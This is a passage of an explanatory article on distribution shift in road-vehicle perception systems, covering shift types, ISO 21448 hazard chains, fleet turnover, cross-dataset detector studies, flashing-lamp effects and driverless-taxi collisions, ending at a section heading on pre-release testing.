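# Distribution Shift over a Vehicle's Lifetime and the Monitoring of Perception after Release

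## Distribution shift and the perception systems of road vehicles

A road vehicle's perception system is the sensors and software that find and classify the road users, obstacles, signs and lanes around it. Most current systems rely on machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a model to examples collected by engineers, who don't have to write down what a car or a pedestrian looks like. The examples come from a limited period and a limited set of places, but the vehicle stays in use for a decade or more, while manufacturers launch new car designs, cities rebuild their streets and people take up new ways of getting around. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use.

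Distribution shift affects both driverless taxis and ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking or lane keeping. A camera and its software can work exactly as they did on the day of release and still miss something because the road has changed.

### How a detector learns, and what a test score measures

An object detector takes in sensor data and returns a list of objects, each with a position and a class such as "car" or "cyclist". The data may be a camera image, a lidar point cloud (points whose distances the sensor measures with laser pulses) or radar returns, which give distance and speed from reflected radio waves. Engineers train a detector on a recorded dataset of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is one sample of sensor data and $y_i$ is its annotation, typically boxes that people have drawn around the objects and labelled by class. The detector is usually a deep neural network,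 a stack of simple calculations with very many adjustable parameters. For each input it outputs probabilities over the possible labels, as an estimate of $p(y \mid x)$. A loss function $\ell$ measures the gap between this output and the annotation, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters in small steps until the average loss is low.

Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, stress that an object-detection network learns correlations between pixel patterns and bounding boxes, not relationships of meaning or cause. A person who sees a car of an unfamiliar shape can reason that it is probably a car because it has wheels and a windscreen and is in a traffic lane. The network has only its learned correlations, which may well carry over to the new shape, since most cars share many features, but nobody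 can be sure without checking.

To measure the detector's quality, engineers run it on test data that they kept out of training, and they average the loss:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The quantity of interest is the expected loss on the road, $R = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[\ell(f(x), y)]$, where $p(x,y)$ is the distribution of situations that the vehicle will meet. As the test set grows, the average loss on it, $\hat{R}$, converges to the expected loss under the distribution that the test samples came from. This equals $R$ if the field has the same distribution, but otherwise the test score may be too good or too bad. Willers and colleagues state the condition in its usual form, that training data, test data and later field data must all be independent samples from the same distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*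 (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the "closed-world assumption".

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes two separate problems that can arise when the condition is not met. The detector may never learn the features it needs if the training data differ from field conditions, and engineers get a wrong estimate of how well it works if the test data differ from them. A new car design usually causes both problems at once, because engineers tend to take their training and test sets from the same recordings.

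Holding data back does not guarantee a sound test. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned the texture. Test data may also not be independent of the training data. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a test set that shares sequences with the training set overstates the detector's accuracy. Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes, avoids some of this by assigning each city to only one split.

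### The kinds of shift

Let $p_S$ be the distribution of the training and test data and $p_T$ the distribution in the field. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found a literature in which different authors used different names for one idea, and proposed a common definition: a shift exists whenever $p_S(x,y) \neq p_T(x,y)$. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

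$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y),$$

and the kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input does not: $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$ while $p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x)$. On the road, this happens when a familiar class takes on a new appearance, such as a car body unlike any in the training images, or when a detector trained on daytime images is used at night.

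*Label shift*, also known as prior probability shift, is a change in how often each class occurs, while each class looks the same as before: $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$ and $p_S(x \mid y) = p_T(x \mid y)$. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) gives the example of a detector trained in one city and used in another with a very different mix of pedestrians and cars. If the detector has a higher error rate on pedestrians, its average error rises in the city with more of them, even though its error rate on each class is unchanged. Label shift can also move the best dividing line between classes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues constructed an artificial case in which a classifier learned to separate two equally common classes, and its dividing line was no longer the best one when one class grew to 80 per cent of the data.

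A *new class* is a kind of object for which the detector has no label: $p_S(y = k) = 0$ but $p_T(y = k) > 0$. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a model trained on Cityscapes, whose predefined classes do not include dogs. The model cannot label those pixels correctly. Hodge and colleagues treat new classes as a form of label shift, but it is better to separate the two, because the standard correction for label shift works only if every class in the field also appears in the training data.

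In *concept shift*, unlike covariate shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but their correct labels change, so that $p_S(x) = p_T(x)$ and $p_S(y \mid x) \neq p_T(y \mid x)$. Suppose a perception system labels each lane as open or closed to the vehicle, and a city opens its bus lanes to all cars without repainting them. The lanes look the same as before, but their correct label changes from closed to open. This makes concept shift hard to notice. A monitor that compares incoming sensor data with the training data can detect an unfamiliar car body, but it can't detect a pure concept shift because the inputs don't differ.

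These kinds of shift occur together on real roads. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered it impossible to solve cases in which both factors change at once. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter makes the related point that nobody can learn a robust classifier without some assumption about how the two distributions relate.

### A new car design and a new kind of vehicle

In a hypothetical example of covariate shift, a manufacturer launches a new car design some time after the release of a perception system, and the system misses that design more often than it misses familiar cars. Here $p(x)$ has changed, because images that had almost no chance of appearing before the launch now appear every day. But $p(y \mid x)$ is the same, because a person labelling a picture of the new design would write "car", and would have done so years earlier if shown a sketch.

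Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term "covariate shift" for problems in which the input causes the label. In perception the label causes the input, because the car's presence causes the image. Under their scheme, a change in how a class looks, while its frequency stays constant, therefore counts as concept shift. According to the textbook chapter, however, the covariate-shift condition also holds whenever the input fully determines the label. It holds for a car that everyone recognises as a car, but less reliably for a vehicle half-hidden behind a van or a body style on which labellers disagree, which is why a change in appearance is only "usually" covariate shift.

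The share of the new design grows with sales. Call one occasion on which the vehicle must perceive a particular road user in order to drive safely an *encounter*, and the share of encounters in which it fails to do so in time the *miss rate*. If the new design makes up a share $q$ of all encounters with cars, the miss rate for cars as a whole is

$$m = (1-q)\,m_{\text{familiar}} + q\,m_{\text{new}}.$$

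At release, $q$ is zero, and the test score estimates only $m_{\text{familiar}}$. More test data from the same period would make that estimate more precise but provide no information about $m_{\text{new}}$.

The standard remedy for covariate shift does not help here either. It retrains the model on the old data with each sample weighted by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, so that situations which have become more common count for more. This works only if every situation in the field had some chance of appearing in the training data. For a design that did not exist when those data were collected, $p_S(x)$ is zero and the weight is infinite. Retraining therefore needs data that contain the new design or something very similar.

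Whether a new kind of vehicle counts as a new class or a covariate shift depends partly on the manufacturer's labelling guide. If the labels are "car", "truck", "bus", "cyclist" and "pedestrian", a small three-wheeled delivery pod fits none of them and is a new class. If the engineers had instead used one broad class, "vehicle", the same pod would be an odd-looking member of it and the shift would be covariate.

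The terminology is not settled. Ferreira and colleagues restrict "covariate shift" to degraded images, for example from fog or a failing sensor, and call the new appearance of a known class "semantic shift". They separate the two because image clean-up or a backup sensor can help against fog but does not help a system recognize an unfamiliar shape.

### Shift as a safety concern

In January 2020, Willers and colleagues, all at the German supplier Robert Bosch, treated this problem as one of vehicle safety. They listed nine "safety concerns", meaning underlying issues in deep learning that can make a driving system unsafe or make its safety hard to assess. One is that the dataset may represent the real world badly from the outset, for example because some conditions are over-represented or because camera angles differ slightly from one car to the next. Another is "distributional shift over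 time", for example when newly released vehicles look different from earlier ones. A manufacturer can work on a poor dataset before release, but Willers and colleagues argue that even a perfect algorithm would face changing inputs afterwards, so the manufacturer also needs measures that work over the whole life of the product.

Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch, revised the list in 2024 after feedback from safety engineers and other specialists. They expanded the nine concerns to fourteen, in four groups: the open world, the data, the characteristics of neural networks, and analysis and evaluation. They kept shift over time unchanged and placed it in the open-world group. They split the concern about unrepresentative data into four, including "domain mismatch", which covers shifts that arise from how engineers capture and process data, such as a different camera model or computer-generated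 images. Abrecht and colleagues accept that one tool may detect both kinds of shift, but they separate them because a manufacturer controls its own data but not the world outside the vehicle.

The line between domain mismatch and shift over time is a little blurred in practice. Abrecht and colleagues also count objects missing from the data because of geography as domain mismatch. A vehicle model that sells well in Japan but is absent from European recordings would then be domain mismatch, and one launched last month would be shift over time, although the detector was trained on neither. The difference still matters to the organisation, because it could have collected data in Japan before release.

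Both papers are structured expert analyses. They make a good case that shift over time belongs in any safety argument for learned perception. A publicly funded German project, Safe AI for Automated Driving, later used the concerns to organise its own argument. Neither paper measures how much a new car design reduces detection.

### From an unfamiliar car to a hazard

Abrecht and colleagues place safety concerns at the start of a causal chain taken from ISO 21448, a standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022). It covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which concerns danger from a system that has no fault. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and software bugs. A detector that misses a new car design has neither problem, since it is doing what its training made it do.

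Suppose a car of the new design is standing at the tail of a motorway queue as an equipped vehicle approaches. The *triggering condition*, the circumstance that starts the sequence, is a car whose appearance the training data did not cover. It activates a *functional insufficiency*, an existing weakness in the detector, whose learned patterns do not respond reliably to this shape. The detector misses the car or detects it too late, which is an *output insufficiency* at the component level. If nothing else in the vehicle compensates, the vehicle keeps its speed towards the queue, which is the *hazardous behaviour*. Whether this causes harm depends on the surroundings and on whether anyone gains control in time.

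A perception error does not always lead to hazardous behaviour. If the detector mistakes a new car model for a van, the vehicle still brakes. Abrecht and colleagues give the similar example of an unknown stop sign that a system mistakes for another sign requiring a stop. Willers and colleagues note that software which tracks objects over time can compensate for a miss in a single frame, but that misses in several consecutive frames are much more serious. Radar or lidar may also detect an obstacle that the camera misses. ISO calls a weakness a single-point insufficiency if it leads to hazardous behaviour by itself, and a multiple-point insufficiency if it does so only together with weaknesses elsewhere.

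The model suits distribution shift well in two ways. First, it separates a weakness from its trigger. The weakness is in the detector from release but has no effect until such a car exists. When another company launches one, the risk rises with no change to the equipped vehicle, which is one reason ISO 21448 extends to monitoring in the field. Second, ISO divides functional insufficiencies into performance insufficiencies and insufficiencies of specification, which roughly matches the difference between a new design and a new kind of vehicle. A specification to "detect cars" covers the new design, but the detector falls short of it. Delivery pods may not be in the specification at all, much like the uncommon road signs left out of the specification in ISO's own example.

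### The operational design domain and who catches an error

Engineers limit a driving system to an *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, such as types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and places. The ODD generally does not protect against unfamiliar cars, because people define it in broad terms. "Motorways, in dry weather" does not specify which car models are on the motorway, and Abrecht and colleagues argue that no description could fix every property that affects the pixels. Hodge and colleagues describe the ODD as a region that the trained model covers only in part. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the ODD, while a rare European sign lies inside it but possibly outside what the model has learned. The new car design is like the rare sign, so a vehicle that checks only whether it is within its ODD will keep driving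 normally when it encounters one.

What happens after a miss depends on who is watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, and ISO 21448 sets out how the work is divided.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who steps in if the system cannot carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
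| 0 (no automation) | No sustained driving | The human driver | The human driver |
| 1 (driver assistance) | Shares steering and speed control with the human | The human driver | The human driver |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | The human driver | The human driver |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Drives | The system itself | A user who stays ready to take over |
| 4 (high automation) | Drives | The system itself | The system itself |
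| 5 (full automation) | Drives | The system itself | The system itself |

Systems at Levels 1 to 4 work only within a limited ODD, and Level 5 has no such limit.

Level 1 is named *driver assistance*, but engineers often use the term for any feature that leaves a human responsible for driving. This includes Levels 1 and 2 and automatic emergency braking, which SAE International excludes from the levels because it intervenes only for a moment. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is a system at Levels 3 to 5, which performs the whole driving task while engaged.

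With driver assistance, the driver is supposed to catch the error. If emergency braking fails to recognise the new design, the driver loses a backup but was already braking for the queue. At Level 2 the system steers and brakes, and the driver's attention can slip. In ISO's example of a highway assistant with a camera that monitors the driver, harm occurs only if the perception of the road fails, the driver is inattentive, and the camera misses the inattention. The safety margin this provides is smaller than it looks if drivers relax because the system nearly always works. SAE International states that a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver.

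When an ADS misses a car, no person is required to notice. Even a Level 3 user, who must be ready to take over, does not have to watch the road. Under ISO's definition, the fallback begins after a failure or after the detection of an insufficiency or potentially hazardous behaviour, and a car the system never detected may trigger none of these. Protection has to come from the vehicle's other sensors and its own monitoring. UN News (2026) reports that new United Nations rules require an ADS to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Competent drivers have little trouble recognising a car of a model they have never seen, so an ADS that overlooks one falls short of them at this task.

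## How cars and roads change, and what that does to detection

To keep a perception system safe for its whole life, a manufacturer needs a list of what will probably change on the road. It can rate each change by *speed*, which is how quickly the new thing becomes a noticeable share of what the vehicles meet, and by *effect*, which is how much worse the system handles it than it handles familiar things. Multiplying the two into a single score would hide some dangerous changes, because a change can put a few people at serious risk while barely affecting the system's average performance.

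### Listing the changes

The PEGASUS model, a German scheme for describing traffic scenarios, gives engineers a good checklist for asking what might be different in five or fifteen years. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) summarises its six layers as road geometry, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes to the road, movable objects including vehicles and pedestrians, environmental influences such as weather, and digital information such as maps.

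Bogdoll and colleagues also sort *corner cases*, the rare or critical situations that are scarce in datasets, by where the difficulty arises. Dead pixels belong to the sensor layer and unknown objects to the content layer. The temporal layer holds cases that only a sequence of images can reveal, such as a pedestrian who walks behind a van and will come out on the other side. This sorting helps with the list because it shows what evidence an engineer would need. An engineer can spot an unfamiliar car body in a single image but needs several to spot a car that moves in an unfamiliar way.

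| Change | Speed | Likely effect on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Body shape and size | Years for one design, with a steady flow across the market | Boxes of the wrong size, possibly missed cars |
| Surface materials and lamps | Years for a new finish or lamp, less than a second for a lamp that flashes | Detections that come and go, mostly in the dark |
| New road users (electric scooters, delivery robots) | Months to a few years in a given city | Wrong class, and so wrong assumptions about speed |
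| Unusual configurations (towed or articulated vehicles) | Always present, but rare | Correct detection, wrong forecast of movement |
| Signs and road works | Overnight at one site | Misread signs, closed lanes that the system treats as open |
| Seasons | Months, repeating every year | Weaker sensor data on all objects |
| Ageing sensors | Gradual, and different in each vehicle | Weaker sensor data on all objects |

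These ratings are rough judgements, and some rows have little measured evidence behind them. The list is also incomplete, because experts can only include what they foresee. Abrecht and colleagues point out that nobody foresaw the electric scooter. Many detection datasets contain no scooter riders, so a detector would generally classify one as a pedestrian. An upright rider does look like a pedestrian, but at twenty kilometres per hour will reach a crossing much sooner than the software allows for. Delivery robots are a different problem because they are low and small and stay on the pavement until they cross.

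Signs and road works change fastest, but each change affects one place. A town can replace a sign or close a lane overnight. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, issued recalls over road closures in 2026.

Seasons repeat, so a manufacturer that records for a full year can cover most of their effects. Snow is a problem over a vehicle's lifetime mainly when combined with something new, such as the first winter of a car design that the engineers recorded only in summer or not at all. *MDT3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2023) lists four sources of difference between driving datasets: weather, sensors, geography and the mix of classes. Fog can weaken or remove lidar returns. The paper also notes that the difference between day and night, which matters a great deal for cameras, is negligible for lidar.

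Abrecht and colleagues observe that an ageing sensor changes the data even if the road stays the same. One mechanism is scattered light. In *PaniCar*, a study of emergency lights, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) mention that lenses collect microscopic scratches in everyday use, which contribute to lens flare, the streaks and spots that a bright source leaves across an image. Such wear differs from one vehicle to the next and affects every class of object at once. A manufacturer would find this wear by comparing old vehicles with new ones, but would find a problem with a new design by comparing car models.

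### How fast the fleet turns over

How fast the change in the table's first row happens depends on how often people replace their cars. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports 289 million light vehicles (cars, SUVs, pickups and vans) in use in the United States, with an average age of 12.8 years. Owners registered more than 16 million new light vehicles in 2024, and about 4.5 per cent of the fleet went to scrap.

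The average has risen since. Herald Economy's *새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026), a Korean report on figures from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, gives a record 13 years for early 2026, up from 10.4 years in 2008. It also reports that more than 110 million vehicles, about 38 per cent of the fleet, are between 6 and 14 years old, which implies a fleet of roughly 290 million. Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecasts new-car sales of 16.1 million in 2026.

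Dividing the number of vehicles in use by the number that enter or leave the fleet each year gives a rough estimate of how long a vehicle lasts, which is different from the average age of vehicles in use. With a fleet of 290 million, annual sales of 16.1 million give a lifespan of 18 years, and the 4.5 per cent of vehicles scrapped each year give 22. In a slowly growing fleet, the true figure lies between the two. A car sold in 2026, and its perception system, may therefore still be in use in the mid-2040s.

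One year's sales amount to 5.6 per cent of the fleet, so vehicles built after a perception system's release could make up as much as 28 per cent of all vehicles after five years and more than half after ten. These are upper limits on the share of unfamiliar cars, because many new cars are of designs already on sale when the engineers collected their data.

Not every launch brings a new appearance. Kirchner (2026), in *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*, reports that Toyota plans 13 new, redesigned and special-edition models over the next year. A special edition probably looks to a detector much like the car it is based on, and a hybrid version differs mostly under the bonnet. The first of the 13, the Scion by Toyota Kei-01, is a low-speed vehicle, which in the United States means a top speed of at most 25 miles per hour. Kirchner doubts that it should count for this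 reason, but it may be the most important launch on the list for perception, because it probably differs more than the others from an ordinary car in both size and speed.

The mix of vehicles on the road also changes gradually, independent of any single launch. S&P Global Mobility found that the number of passenger cars in use had fallen below 100 million for the first time since the 1970s, as buyers moved to SUVs and pickups. The average vehicle on American roads is therefore getting bigger.

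Some countries replace their cars much faster than others. According to Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026), the average American car is nearly twice as old as the average Chinese car. New designs spread faster on Chinese roads, so a training set recorded there goes out of date sooner.

### A new design in numbers

The sales figures and miss rates in this example of the hypothetical new car design are invented. The design sells 60,000 a year in the United States, so after five years 300,000 are in use, or 0.1 per cent of 290 million vehicles. Suppose that equipped vehicles encounter cars in proportion to their numbers, so the design also makes up 0.1 per cent of encounters with cars. The system misses familiar cars in 1 encounter out of 100,000, and the new design in 1 out of 1,000.

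When there are several designs, the formula for the overall miss rate becomes a sum over designs of traffic share times miss rate:

$$m = \sum_d q_d\, m_d, \qquad \sum_d q_d = 1,$$

where $q_d$ is the share of encounters that involve design $d$ and $m_d$ is the miss rate for that design. With one new design and all other cars grouped together as familiar, the rate per 100,000 encounters is

$$m = 0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100 \approx 1.1.$$

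Before the new design launched, the overall miss rate was 1.0. Five years later it has risen by only a tenth, although the system is a hundred times more likely to miss the new design than any other car. People in a car of the new design face that higher risk of being missed each time a vehicle with the system approaches.

| Share of the new design in encounters | Overall miss rate per 100,000 | Share of all misses that involve the new design |
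|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 5% | 6.0 | 84% |

The last column may be the most useful one for an analyst reviewing recorded misses. When the design makes up 0.1 per cent of encounters, it accounts for about a tenth of the misses, so it would stand out if the analyst knew which car model was in each recording. A glance at the overall miss rate would not reveal it, because changes in weather or traffic can easily move that rate by a tenth, and engineers have to check a very large number of encounters to measure such a small rise.

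If $r$ is the ratio of the two miss rates, here 100, the overall rate grows by the factor $1 + q(r-1)$. It doubles when the share $q$ reaches $1/(r-1)$, or about 1 per cent, which is 2.9 million cars. At 60,000 sales a year, a single design would need 48 years to reach that share, longer than the cars last, so it cannot double the national rate.

It could still double the rate in some places. A taxi company or delivery firm that buys one model in bulk can push that model's share in a city centre far above the national figure. Several designs may also share the feature that causes the misses, such as an unusual rear end without a visible bumper. Ten such designs with the same sales would together make up 1 per cent of all vehicles in five years.

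The usual training procedure does nothing to correct for this. A standard loss function weights every training sample equally, so it reflects how common a situation is but not how bad the outcome would be. Abrecht and colleagues contrast this with safety engineering, where risk is typically the product of exposure and severity. Rare events with severe consequences can therefore matter as much for safety as frequent mild ones, and hitting a stationary car at motorway speed is severe whatever model the car is.

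### When the cars are a different size

The hundredfold ratio in the example is an assumption. The closest well-documented experiment on what happens to real detectors when the cars change compares places rather than years. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used five public datasets of lidar recordings with annotated three-dimensional boxes. KITTI comes from the area around Karlsruhe in Germany, Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo come from American cities, and nuScenes comes from Boston and Singapore. Wang and colleagues trained a detector called PointRCNN on each dataset and tested it on all five.

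They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more cars and falls as it raises more false alarms. A detection counted as correct only if the predicted and annotated boxes had an *intersection over union* (IoU) of at least 0.7. IoU is the volume that the two boxes share divided by the volume that they cover together.

On nearby, unobstructed cars in the Waymo data, a detector trained on Waymo scored 85.3 and one trained on KITTI scored 11.9. On KITTI, the Waymo detector scored 13.1 and the KITTI detector scored 82.5. The gap was much smaller between two American datasets. On Lyft, the Waymo detector scored 74.5 and the Lyft detector scored 87.3.

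To find the cause, Wang and colleagues relaxed the overlap threshold on KITTI. At an IoU threshold of 0.4 or less, detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. The detectors had found the cars but put boxes of the wrong size around them, close to the sizes in the training data even where the real cars were smaller.

Average car sizes show why this lowers the score so much. The average car measures 3.89 by 1.62 by 1.53 metres in KITTI and 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79 metres in Waymo. If a detector centres a KITTI-sized box exactly on a Waymo car, the small box lies wholly inside the large one, and the IoU is the ratio of their volumes, 0.53. This is below the 0.7 threshold, so the metric counts the detection as a failure even though its position is correct.

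In a second test, Wang and colleagues gave each detected car its true dimensions but left its position and direction unchanged. This raised the KITTI detector's score on Waymo from 11.9 to 77.1. They then tried two corrections that a company could use in practice. The first, *statistical normalisation*, needs no annotated data from the new place. Engineers resize every car in the German training scenes by the difference between the average American and average German car sizes, move the lidar points on the car to match, and train the detector a little further on the altered scenes. The second is to continue training on just ten annotated scenes from the new place.

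The scores below are for nearby, unobstructed cars and a detector trained on KITTI.

| Tested on | No correction | Average sizes from the target dataset | Average sizes from car sales | Ten annotated scenes | Trained on the target dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 48.2 | 32.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Lyft | 51.8 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 78.1 | 87.3 |
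| Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 22.8 | 70.9 | 85.3 |

Of these corrections, the one from sales data is most like preparing for a future fleet, because it uses no recordings. Wang and colleagues took four years of car sales in Germany and the United States and found average lengths of 4.40 and 5.15 metres. Correcting with the sales data worked about as well as using the sizes from the datasets on Lyft and nuScenes, but it recovered only a small part of the loss on Waymo. This is probably because the sales figures differ by only 14 centimetres in width, while the cars in Waymo are 49 centimetres wider than those in KITTI.

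Adding the size difference to the detector's finished boxes, the simplest correction, often made the results worse. On Argoverse the score fell from 27.7 to 9.0. The detector had already enlarged its boxes somewhat in response to the lidar points from bigger cars, so adding the full difference made them too large. This suggests that a detector has a strong bias toward the sizes it learned in training but still adapts partly to new ones.

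The results are mildly encouraging for a car design launched after training. Carmakers publish a new model's dimensions before the first customer drives one, so engineers could rescale familiar cars in their recordings to match before the launch. Soum-Fontez and colleagues object to the size correction because statistics on the target annotations are rarely available in practice. Their objection is fair when a detector moves to an unknown place with unknown labelling habits, but it is weaker for a single car model with a published specification. Rescaling only corrects for size, so it doesn't help with an unfamiliar outline or material.

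The study is less useful for estimating the miss rate, because the detectors found most of these cars. Wang and colleagues point out that a sensor sees a car from only one side, so a network has to estimate the hidden depth of the box from its training data. If the near face of the box is right and the far end is wrong, a vehicle approaching from behind will probably brake in time. The error matters more when the vehicle has to judge whether a long pickup has cleared a junction.

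The datasets differed in their sensors and labels as well as their cars. Waymo used five lidar sensors and nuScenes used one with 32 beams, so a car in the Waymo data had about ten times as many lidar points as one in nuScenes. Argoverse labels the Ford F-Series pickup as a car, nuScenes labels some of these pickups as trucks, and Waymo has one category for all vehicles. The detectors are also old now.

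### Later comparisons, and the test that is mostly missing

Soum-Fontez and colleagues repeated the test with two detectors, four datasets and five broad classes, from small vehicles to pedestrians. Their score averages over classes, so it is not comparable with the figures above. The newer detector, CenterPoint, scored 3.0 on Waymo when trained on KITTI and 40.2 when trained on Waymo. On KITTI, a detector trained on the Chinese dataset ONCE scored 43.0, close to the 47.4 of one trained on KITTI, while one trained on nuScenes scored only 12.6.

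No dataset was the best source for everything. Detectors trained on Waymo usually transferred well to pedestrians, but poorly to vehicles whose dimensions differed a lot from those in Waymo. This fits the size explanation, since Wang and colleagues found that annotated pedestrians differed much less in size between their datasets than cars did. Soum-Fontez and colleagues also found differences in labelling. In ONCE, the box for a cyclist covers only the bicycle, while in KITTI it includes the rider, so some of the apparent failure comes from labelling rules rather than from differences on the road.

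In both studies, the car, sensor, street and labelling guide all change together, so neither isolates the effect of a new car design on familiar roads. A direct test would use the same equipped vehicle on the same routes, set a cutoff date for training data, and compare the miss rates for car models launched before and after that date. The two groups would have to be matched for distance, lighting and how much of the car is hidden. Published tests of this kind are scarce, so the value of $r$ for a typical new car is largely unknown outside the companies that could measure it. It may well be close to 1 for most designs and high for a few unusual ones.

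Some image collections track visual change over the years. The CLEAR benchmark, published by Zhiqiu Lin and colleagues in 2021, sorts internet photographs taken between 2004 and 2014 by period, for a handful of classes that include buses and cameras. Models are trained on one period and tested on the next. This is the right design for measuring the effect of time, but the models only have to name the main subject of a photograph, while a detector in a moving vehicle has to find a partly hidden car at a distance. The benchmark supports testing models on data collected after their training data, but it gives no miss rate for cars.

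### Flashing lamps

A familiar car can also become briefly hard to detect. Feldman and colleagues started from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a driver assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators named driver distraction as a primary cause, but Feldman and colleagues asked whether the flashing lights might also have affected the cameras.

Researchers mounted red and blue emergency lights on a white Honda Civic and filmed it for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, keeping the lights off for the first half and on for the second. They ran four widely used open-source detectors on the frames. A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a driving system ignores objects that score below some threshold. The scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, falling below 0.4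 for three of the detectors. In one pair of frames, the SSD detector's score was 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them.

A detector's confidence scores can rise and fall with the flashing of a car's emergency lights. In a dashboard camera recording, the scores did so about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency that a light sensor measured from the same type of lamp in a laboratory. The effect also depended on the lamps used. With a blue set, the detector Faster R-CNN found the car in 90 per cent of frames at a strict threshold of 0.9, but with a red and blue set its score was below 0.4 in a fifth of the frames. A police force that buys a new model of light bar may therefore change how well a detector detects its cars.

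Darkness made the effect worse. Feldman and colleagues filmed a car from five metres away as evening fell, and Faster R-CNN's lowest score dropped from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in the dark.

Three programs that track objects from frame to frame failed to bridge these gaps, possibly because the gaps last too long. At 24 frames a second, one cycle of a lamp that flashes 1.3 times a second lasts about 18 frames. If the score is low for half of the cycle, the tracker gets no reliable detections for about nine frames in a row, and a vehicle at 110 kilometres per hour travels nearly 12 metres in that time.

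Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's software, so these detectors were not the ones in the cars. They warn that the real causes of the crashes may be different. All four detectors were pretrained on a general collection of everyday photographs, and none was trained on driving data for these tests. The result is still relevant to real systems, because the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told them that it knew of some driver assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

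The remedy they tried also suggests that part of the cause was the usual training data, which left out flashing police lights even though these have been on the road for decades. They found few public images of emergency vehicles with their lights on at night, so they added artificial flashes to about 27,500 night-time driving images and trained a second copy of the detector on them, with a filter that removes flare. For two detectors, the average confidence in detecting cars rose by 0.20 and the lower end of the range rose by 0.33.

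### Vehicles that the system sees but misjudges

Two collisions of driverless taxis involved vehicles in unusual configurations, and in both cases the company traced the error to a prediction of how the vehicle would move. On 23 March 2023, a car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, in San Francisco at about 10 miles per hour.

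According to Cruise's April 2023 account, the car had at first detected both sections and recognised the bus as articulated. The bus then pulled out in front of it, and the rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the front section, which the car could no longer detect, rather than from the rear section directly ahead, which was slowing down. The car braked too late. Nobody was hurt, and Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles.

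On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo car struck a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision caused injuries. Waymo said in February 2024 that its software had predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly because of the persistent mismatch between the orientations of the pickup and the tow truck. It recalled the software on 444 vehicles after it had already updated them.

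The software lacked a correct model of two rare situations, an articulated bus whose front half was out of sight and a towed pickup that did not face its direction of travel. Neither is a distribution shift in the simple sense of a new object on the road, because San Francisco has had articulated buses for decades and tow trucks are common.

The evidence covers four kinds of error, and engineers have to fix each one differently. A detector can miss an object, which may happen with flashing lights in the dark. It can draw a box of the wrong size, as in the move from Germany to the United States, or assign the wrong class, as when it labels a scooter rider a pedestrian. Or the detector can get all of this right, and the software that predicts where the object will go can still be wrong. For example, training the detector on more pictures of towed pickups would do little to fix a forecast that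 assumes vehicles move in the direction they point.

The distinction also affects the calculation in the invented example. According to the companies, the software detected both the bus and the pickup, so neither collision would have raised the miss rate.

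## What testing before release can and cannot show

Before release, a manufacturer drives test vehicles on public roads and uses their error count to estimate how often the system will fail for customers. Testers need a very large number of encounters to establish a low error rate, and the estimate covers only the road users that the test vehicles could have met.

### What zero failures prove

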